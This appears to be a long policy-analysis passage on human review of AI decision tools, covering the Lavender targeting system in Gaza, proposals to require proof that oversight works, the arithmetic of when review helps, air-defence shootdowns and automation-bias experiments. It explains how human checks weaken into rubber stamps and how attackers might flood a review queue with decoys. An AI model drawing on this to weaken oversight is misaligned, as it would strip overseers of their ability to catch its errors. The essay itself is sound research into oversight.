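### Lavender

The twenty-second figure comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published with Local Call in April 2024. It drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They described a program, Lavender, that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The program learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for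 people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. For suspected junior militants, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence and had to confirm only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. B. said the human in this process contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

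Listening for a man's voice is a check in the narrow sense that it could lead to rejection, but it could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the voice test.

The accepted error rate was therefore about 10%, which on a list of 37,000 would be about 3,700 people. The real number could well have been higher. B. also said that on days when targets ran short the army attacked "at a lower threshold", and that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample drawn at one threshold doesn't establish the error rate of a list drawn at a lower one. The 10% also excludes the families of the men on the list. Officers said the army usually struck these men at home, and for a time allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

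The Israeli military denied most of this. Its statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The military said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE also defends the procedures, arguing that AI is used only in early intelligence gathering and that corroboration and legal review follow.

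The denial about prediction is hard to accept as it stands. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said. The denial about checking is harder to assess, because officers in a hurry may skip an independent examination that a directive requires.

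Later reporting qualified this account but did not refute it. For *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published in The Washington Post, Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a tool that mainly proposes structures, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be confirmed by two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

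The Washington Post also said that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish findings by software from findings by people, so the commanders couldn't have applied extra scepticism to the AI's findings. The Israeli military replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work at the reported 20 seconds each, but 185,000 hours at the reported five hours each.

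Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They make this claim in one footnote of an article about an experiment with West Point cadets, and cite only Dwoskin's investigation. The investigation partly supports them, since many reviews evidently took much longer than 20 seconds, but it also contains independent testimony that soldiers sometimes checked only the target's sex, or nothing. The footnote is therefore too strong if it means that 20-second reviews didn't happen, though it is right if it means only that they weren't typical of the whole war.

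The explanation based on commanders' thresholds is also compatible with the first account. Abraham had already reported that people raised and lowered those thresholds, and a follow-up in +972 Magazine the same month quoted several experts who blamed human decisions more than the technology.

It is reasonably well established that Lavender scored people, that the military relaxed its rules on corroboration early in the war, and that for some targets at some times the human check was close to nothing. How many targets were handled this way, and for how long, is still disputed. One of Abraham's own sources thought that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. The 10% figure rests on officers' accounts of an internal sample that no outsider has seen. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers*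 (2024) concluded that four Israeli military tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it doesn't give an error rate. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

### Has review failed, or has nobody tried it?

Lavender is poor evidence that people can't supervise such a machine, though critics often cite it as proof. If the officers' accounts are right, B.'s superiors had decided that nobody needed to examine the evidence, because the sample indicated that the list was right nine times in ten. The accounts don't describe B. examining the evidence and wrongly trusting the software. One officer defended the policy openly, saying that in war there was no time to "incriminate every target". The policy was a choice about how many mistakes to tolerate,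 and it would have been much the same if clerks had compiled the list.

It is better evidence for Green's second charge. The military could say publicly that an analyst examined every target, and its directives apparently required this, but some of the people doing the examining saw themselves as a rubber stamp.

The evidence for Green's first charge, that people can't review software's output effectively, is broad but comes mostly from work outside intelligence. Green also hedges on the charge, saying that how far better design could improve human review is "an open empirical question". One idea Green thinks worth testing is asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the software's.

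More hopeful researchers accept much of the diagnosis. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing oversight among several people instead of relying on one. Somebody checks individual outputs, somebody else watches for patterns of error across many cases and can have the system retrained, and a third group enforces the rules. This is more a proposal than a finding, since they admit that the conditions for success are "yet to be understood".

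Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But armed forces control their users far more closely than most employers do, through training, testing and doctrine. Kahn's example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. This works partly because the Navy can see immediately whether a launch has gone wrong, whereas an analyst who flags the wrong student may never find out.

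On this evidence, "cannot" is too strong. But Green's policy argument depends only on the weaker claim that agencies rely on review without having shown that it works, and that claim looks sound.

### Would Green's remedy work in secret?

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify a tool in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be forbidden outright. Whether others were allowed would depend on how reliable the software has proved and how much the decision calls for individual judgement.

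| | Little individual judgement needed | Much individual judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps where research shows a benefit |

If people and software would share the work, the agency would also have to show that people can oversee the tool and that the two make better decisions together. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public first, then with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring it after adoption. Finally, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the tool. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance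 technology.

The screening tool that flagged the student might well fall in the top right of the table, since about 99% of its flags are false and each one requires a judgement about a person. But without such a tool, people can't read the messages of 10 million others. Green would presumably say that the agency should find another way to look for attackers. Perhaps it should, but few intelligence chiefs would accept that.

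Secrecy is the larger difficulty. A city council can debate cameras in public, but an intelligence agency will not publish how well its analysts catch a tool's mistakes, because an adversary could use that information. Without outside approval, the agency that wants the tool also designs the test, marks it and files the result, so its report goes unexamined, just as the reviewer did.

Lavender is an example of this problem. Before relying on the tool, the army checked a random sample of its output by hand, which was a respectable test. But it tested only the software, not the people reviewing the output, and according to the officers, the result became the reason for doing less review.

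Green's wording would allow an outside overseer with security clearance, such as a legislative committee, to stand in for the public. This would be a weaker safeguard, since the people whom the tool might wrongly flag would have no say. Even so, requiring an agency to show a measured result to someone who can refuse approval is a stronger check than relying on its promise that a human will review the output.

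The approval would also have to cover changes in how a tool is used. A committee might reasonably have approved Lavender when it was an auxiliary tool whose predictions needed corroboration from two human sources. Within weeks of the war's start, the military had relaxed that rule and was changing from day to day the score needed to list a person, though the software was the same. Green's proposal includes monitoring after adoption, but it would also need to require a new approval whenever an agency lowers that score or shortens the check.

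## Two further views: redesign the work around the check, or rely on the machine more

The human check on Lavender's lists weakened when the military changed the working arrangements around the software. Some researchers think that whether a check works depends largely on these arrangements, and that agencies should design them as carefully as the software. Others think the check itself is often the problem, because if a tool is more accurate than its reviewers, each human step takes time and gives someone another chance to reject a correct answer.

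### Designing the check

Gaube and colleagues, who proposed dividing oversight among several people, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer who approves everything does not meet that standard, however senior or well trained.

Their framework calls the three layers of that division real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Suppose an analyst at the centre that keeps the watchlist reviews people a tool has flagged. The analyst's decision on each flag is real-time oversight. In the systemic layer, somebody might notice that analysts rejected forty flags last month because the tool mistook wedding plans for attack plans, and have it retrained. In the compliance layer, a lawyer might find that some names that analysts confirmed never met the legal standard for listing, and make the agency correct its process.

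Each layer depends on the others. The analyst sees one flag at a time and can't tell that the tool is wrong twice as often in one dialect as in another. Someone who reviews the totals can, but only if analysts record why they rejected each flag. If the screen has a "reject" button but no box for a reason, the reviewer gets little more than a count of rejections.

The framework also separates three levels of success. In a takeover, a person steps in when the tool fails or reaches the limit of what it can do, for example when it can't interpret a message in slang and passes it to the analyst. Error detection is harder, because the tool gives no warning and the analyst has to notice that a high-confidence flag is wrong. The most demanding level is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which the analyst catches wrong flags and leaves right ones alone well enough that person and tool together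 do better than either would alone.

An agency that promises a "human check" could mean any of these. Takeover may be harder than it sounds, because it needs an analyst who can still do the job without the tool, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode that skill. Error detection does not guarantee synergy, because an analyst could catch plenty of false flags but also throw out so many real targets that the watchlist ends up worse than the tool's own.

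The framework draws on an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which sets out four conditions for effective oversight. One is the power to intervene, which requires more than a button for removing names. If the tool flags the same person again the next morning, or a supervisor routinely restores the names the analyst removes, the analyst has little power over the watchlist. The analyst also needs access to relevant information, such as the original messages, the reason for the flag, and how often similar flags turn out to be wrong.

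The other two conditions concern the analyst's state of mind. Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgement, which exhaustion or fear of a superior can take away. Fitting intentions means the analyst wants to get the list right, and agencies can undermine this without meaning to. If an analyst faces no penalty for confirming an innocent person, but would lose their career for removing a future attacker, a sensible analyst will confirm nearly everybody.

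Gaube and colleagues break the information condition down further. Suppose the suspicious "delivery" in a message took place two years ago. If the date is missing from the analyst's screen, the remedy is a better data feed. If it is in a tab that nobody opens, the remedy is a better layout. If the analyst reads it but doesn't see why it matters, the remedy is better training. An agency that responds to every missed error with more training will therefore often be fixing the wrong problem.

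All this helps find faults, but it isn't yet evidence that fixing them works. The researchers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether anyone caught more errors afterwards. The hiring exercise showed that two people officially shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other, a risk also faced by the analyst and the supervisor in the Ohio student's case.

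The theory may also be hard to disprove, because after any failed check someone can name a condition that the reviewer lacked. To support it, its proponents need to show that reviewers with the time, sources and authority it calls for catch clearly more wrong outputs than reviewers without them.

Gaube and colleagues concede that where many AI agents work together, people may be unable to check outputs as they appear, so developers would have to build in restrictions beforehand. They also concede that attackers may target the oversight itself. A foreign intelligence service that knew how the watchlist queue worked could fill it with decoys until the analysts stopped reading closely.

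### When checking does harm

Green doubts that staff can catch the mistakes of a tool that outperforms them, and would often not use the tool. Someone who shares that doubt could instead keep the tool and drop the human check. By late 2026 the best AI models outperform many human reviewers on many tasks, and they are improving much faster than the reviewers.

Suppose a tool sorts 100 messages into threatening and harmless and gets 95 right. A reviewer corrects three of the five mistakes but also overrules five of the 95 right answers, as reviewers in experiments sometimes do. The agency has paid for a review that lowered the number of right answers from 95 to 93.

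More generally, let *p* be the share of the tool's outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. For a simple choice between two answers, review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *r*

As a tool becomes more accurate, its reviewer must get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones for the review to do any good. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

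By the same formula, review is worthwhile when the tool is looking for rare targets. In the invented screening of 10 million people, only about 1% of the flags were right. The same reviewer, who catches 60% of wrong outputs and rejects about 5% of right ones, would clear about 6,000 innocent people and wrongly clear about five real targets. Missing five attackers is serious, but few people would prefer to leave all 10,000 innocent people on the list. The case for dropping the check is therefore much stronger for sorting routine messages than for listing people. The formula counts every mistake as equally bad, and an agency that thought a false accusation far worse than a missed message might reasonably accept the 93.

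Delay also harms people. With only three reviewers, the agency in that screening would need about a year to review one month's flags. An attacker near the bottom of the pile would have that year to act, and an innocent traveller might wait as long to be cleared.

In its January strategy for AI, the US Department of War (2026) told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what people intend. It calls for removing "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. An analyst at the NSA, which is part of the department, might learn how one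 model fails and be using another a month later.

The strategy doesn't argue for or against human review of outputs. It orders officials to measure how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but it doesn't mention measuring how many of the AI's errors people catch.

CIA director John Ratcliffe promised in a June 2026 speech to take "smart risks" and said that a risk-free approach to new technology doesn't exist (CIA text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He wants to complete most technology purchases within six months. They used to take up to two years, plus at least nine months for a security assessment. But he also said that "only people can decide which path to follow", and nothing in these remarks is incompatible with wanting an analyst to check every flag.

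The Pentagon has moved closer to reducing the human role in the use of weapons. Under its revised principles, AI would initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people now take the first step, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Some in Congress want to preserve human oversight. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the Pentagon's existing rule on human oversight of autonomous weapons into law, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Critics at a hearing in Washington that September warned that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio (2026) reported.

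### What average accuracy leaves out

A tool's average accuracy doesn't settle who should answer for a decision about a particular person. If a tool is right about 99 in 100 listed travellers, the traveller listed wrongly still deserves an explanation, which the accuracy rate doesn't provide, and needs someone with the power to take their name off the list.

That objection is serious, but meeting it requires somebody to be responsible for each decision and able to reverse it, not to reread every message. An agency could do this by making the official who chose the tool answer for its errors and giving listed people a quick way to appeal. Secrecy makes appeals difficult, though, because people often don't know that an agency has listed them.

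An average can also hide failures on rare and novel cases. Suppose 10 messages in 1,000 use a code that a group has just invented. A tool that read the other 990 perfectly but missed all ten would be 99% accurate and useless against that group. An analyst who made many more mistakes overall but recognised the code would be worth employing. Adversaries have good reason to look for such gaps.

People aren't reliably good at recognizing something new either, and an analyst who has read 900 harmless messages that day may well miss the ten that matter. How much a human check helps depends heavily on whether the reviewer's mistakes differ from the tool's. If both miss the same ten messages, the agency has spent the analyst's time and still doesn't have them.

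### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Military crews have worked with highly automated air-defence systems for decades, and official inquiries have published details of some of their worst mistakes. Two of the best-known cases seem at first to support opposite conclusions.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust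 the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The crew's trust was only part of the problem. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the British inquiry thought they should have been based on the threat from Iraq. US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

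In April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot even though three groups of people had looked at the pilot's aircraft. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. This is the base-rate problem again. Batteries probably had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control. But it also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged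 all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Slower crews might not have stopped all nine.

The earlier case involved the Navy's Aegis system. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from witness accounts and the ship's data tapes.

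One sailor reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had to move the equipment's range setting by hand and had left it on the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though according to the tapes it was climbing the whole time. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own display, which would have shown the mistake, and said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who had made the reports.

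One officer did object, jumping up two or three minutes before the missiles were launched to tell the captain that this might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but it didn't change the outcome.

| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile heading for the battery | A climbing aircraft of unknown type |
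| What the crew believed | The same | An Iranian F-14, descending to attack |
| Time to decide | About one minute | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Obstacles to checking | No wider air picture; missing codes | A gun battle; no live altitude on the shared screens |
| Changes that officials sought | More operator control; better identification | Clearer displays; an officer to confirm critical reports |

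Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the *Vincennes* investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. His view supports relying on the machine more. But Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter. He pointed out that Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one wasn't an F-14.

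Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it had identified a civilian aircraft. It had the altitude right, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The adviser relied on colleagues and didn't look at the display, and the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 apparently began with a sailor who trusted a misleading electronic reading. So this isn't a clear case of people distrusting a machine.

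Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, make a stronger case when they compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things, including launching missiles without human input. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

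The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the transponder equipment might malfunction. But in the same manual it told crews who were short of time to assume that an aircraft that did not reply correctly was an enemy. So even a service that prefers human judgement may write a rule that gives people little chance to use it.

CSET's comparison shows that organisations can use similar machines in very different ways. It can't show which way is safer, because it rests on a few accidents in different conflicts and doesn't count the times crews rightly held their fire. The Navy's approach hasn't ended such accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

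A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but probably not the airliner, while an instruction to trust it more might have helped only the airliner. The redesign view fits both cases better. The Patriot crew lacked information that might well have changed its decision, and the adviser on the *Vincennes* had the information but didn't look at it. Crowe suggested showing on the shared screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and having a senior officer confirm important reports just before firing. Both are sensible ideas, but neither accident tested them, and an analyst with a watchlist flag usually has more than a minute to think.

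### The disputed questions

People who hold the four views disagree partly about values, such as how many innocent people an agency may flag to find one attacker. They also expect different results when a person checks a machine, and evidence can help show which expectations are right.

1. How often do reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones? Officials who rely on trained personnel need both rates to be low. Green expects reviewers to miss many of the wrong outputs, while people who would rely on the machine more expect them to throw away many of the right ones.
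2. Do reviewers catch the rare and novel errors that a tool makes, or do they miss the same cases?
3. Does training change what reviewers do with a real queue, or only what they know about the tool?
4. How much better do reviewers get with more time, fewer cases and clearer screens? If the answer is "hardly at all", the redesign view is wrong.
5. Can an agency hold people responsible in daily work according to how much control they had, including whoever set the threshold and the workload?
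6. Can anyone, inside an agency or outside it, tell a real check from a rubber stamp?

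## How often reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

No intelligence agency is known to have published the share of wrong outputs its reviewers accept or the share of right ones they reject. Researchers have measured one or both in other groups, including army cadets, passport staff, radiologists and members of the public. People in all of these groups make mistakes when they check an output or take advice, but it is harder to determine how often, partly because researchers count the mistakes differently.

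### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment closest to intelligence work, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The five harder rounds completely hid one of the three identifying features, so the main results cover only the five easier rounds, in which cadets could check the advice against the picture.

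The comparison group was 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries that used the same task. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
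| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 8.3% figures describe the same mistakes. Cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but the AI was wrong in only about half of the 516. Among the rounds where it was wrong, the rate was about 8%, or 8.3% after the researchers' statistical model adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agency that wants to know what happens when its tool is wrong.

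Even the higher figure probably understates how often cadets accepted the AI's wrong answers, because it counts only those who changed their answer. If a cadet had already mistaken an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet kept the wrong answer and did not count as having followed the AI. In an agency, a reviewer in that position would have approved the wrong output. Cadets got 23% of the untimed practice pictures wrong. If they did about as badly in the easier rounds, they would have approved roughly three in ten of the AI's wrong answers.

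The 45% has the opposite problem. The paper presents it as the rate at which people rejected right advice, but it seems to include cadets who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The paper describes the count as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, and gives a total of 516. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the whole group had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 must therefore include nearly all of these, among them the many in which cadet and AI agreed from the start. So the 45% doesn't show how often people refused a good correction, and the paper's conclusion that this mistake was far more common than following bad advice is not secure.

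The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one less than half as often as civilians did, and the margins of error around the two adjusted rates do not overlap. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and West Point's teaching about AI helped the cadets do better, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. Fewer than half of those invited volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the civilians. They also got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who are sure of their own answer have less reason to change it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But in the same analysis they found no link between a person's background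 in AI and their tendency to follow its wrong advice, which counts against the theory that learning about AI made the difference.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good calibration. In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, although giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible in general. An analyst who trusts a tool because of what its vendor says about testing may likewise trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

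Most of these cadets were about 22 years old and had never worked as analysts. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors, because in the rounds without advice nobody had a chance to reconsider.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the earlier nine-country survey. The survey gave 9,000 adults the aircraft task and scored each person's background in AI based on factual knowledge, familiarity and experience.

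People who scored lowest on AI background changed their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, someone who has never knowingly used AI is wary of it, a casual user trusts it too much, and an expert has learned where it goes wrong.

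The curve is suggestive, but it measures how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop from 25% to 16% could mean that experts recognise bad advice, or only that they are less willing to take any advice. The sample also included few experts, as only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, an agency that gives its staff a short introduction to AI should consider that the training might make them trust AI more.

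### Choosing from a list of faces

Face matching offers better evidence because researchers have tested people who do it for a living and because intelligence personnel do it too. Matching unfamiliar faces is much harder than most people expect.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on the tests that both groups took.

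Software did not pick out the lookalikes in that test, but it did in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). The researchers took photographs from real passport applications and had commercial software search a database of more than a million passport holders for the most similar faces. Staff then saw the applicant's photograph above eight candidates, and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't there. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

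| | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% while finding no fraud. The comparison is therefore a little unfair, but it gives an idea of how much the ordinary review added.

Years of service made no difference to the scores, which ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed the right one about as often as everyone else. Because the study had only seven examiners, who were not chosen at random, it can't show whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explains their advantage.

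White and colleagues also suggest that the software made the task so hard because it is good at finding lookalikes, and a bigger database contains closer ones. The reviewer therefore sees the eight people in the country most likely to be mistaken for the person in the photo. Clearview AI searches a vastly larger collection. Its matching is probably much better than that of the 2015 software, but when the right person isn't in the database, the closest lookalike will also resemble them more.

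### When the software gives a verdict

In the passport experiment, the software provided candidates and the staff made the choice. Other tools give the operator a judgment that two photographs show the same person.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether being told that two faces match, or don't, changes people's judgement. Volunteers judged twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the labels came from a computer or another human, but the labels bore no relation to the truth. When a pair showed two different people, volunteers wrongly called it a match 19% of the time with no label, 25% with the label "same person" and 17% with the label "different people".

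The label might distract people, so that they look less carefully and become worse at telling faces apart, or it might change how much likeness they require before calling two faces a match. Psychologists can separate these explanations by looking at right and wrong answers together. If people had become worse at telling faces apart, they would have wrongly accepted more strangers without recognising more true matches. In this experiment, volunteers accepted more strangers and more true matches with the "same person" label than with the "different people" label, and their ability to tell faces apart did not measurably change, so they were requiring less likeness.

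Telling reviewers to look harder may not help much, since these volunteers were apparently looking hard enough. It also made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted people's identifications than computers'. A 2025 experiment, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found something similar when the earlier opinion came from a fictional expert with exceptional ability. People who were good at recognising faces were just as easily influenced.

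Confidence scores and background information can also affect people's judgments. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to act as examiners and compare a suspect from a real surveillance image with three presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and participants thought the face with the 98 looked most like the suspect. But the scores didn't affect whom participants finally identified. Among those who identified anyone, roughly a third chose the face with each score.

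In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka attached invented life histories instead of scores, and people most often mistook the candidate whose history suggested guilt for the suspect. This is worrying for agencies because a name on a watchlist usually comes with a file. In the task with the scores, 110 of the 149 people identified an innocent man, and only 37 said that none of the three was the suspect.

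### Two error rates for one tool

These studies used labels or scores that were no better than chance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested a more realistic aid, a simulated face-recognition system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs of faces. They told their 129 participants, members of the American public, exactly how accurate it was. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and gave an answer, then saw the system's answer and responded again.

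The reviewers were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% of the time with the system's help. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had accepted every verdict the system gave.

The published counts suggest, as a rough estimate, that people ended up accepting about three quarters of the system's mistakes and rejecting about one in six of its right answers. When a tool is right 92.3% of the time, a reviewer has to be about 12 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one before the review improves accuracy. These people were less than twice as likely to do so.

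They also accepted bad corrections almost as often as good ones. When the system's answer differed from theirs, people changed their answer about half the time if they had been wrong and roughly four times in ten if they had been right. They changed their answers most often when they had been guessing, which is sensible but helps only if the system is more reliable on the faces that people find difficult.

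Hua and colleagues created the system's six mistakes by reversing the real software's closest calls. People working alone were also least accurate on those six pairs, getting fewer than half right by the same rough calculation. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) found a moderate link between how similar the software and people judged genuine matches to be. People's mistakes therefore partly overlap with the software's, so a reviewer can still help, but less than a second, unrelated test would.

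Mueller and colleagues also tested a system that made no mistakes. They told 110 Londoners that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Everyone overruled it at least once, so nobody matched its perfect score. Only 10% of the pairs showed two different people, which is closer to a real passport desk, where impostors are rare. People did worse on those pairs than on the genuine matches. Those who saw only the verdict "match" or "mismatch" soon became more likely to say "match", but this tendency was weaker among those who saw a similarity score.

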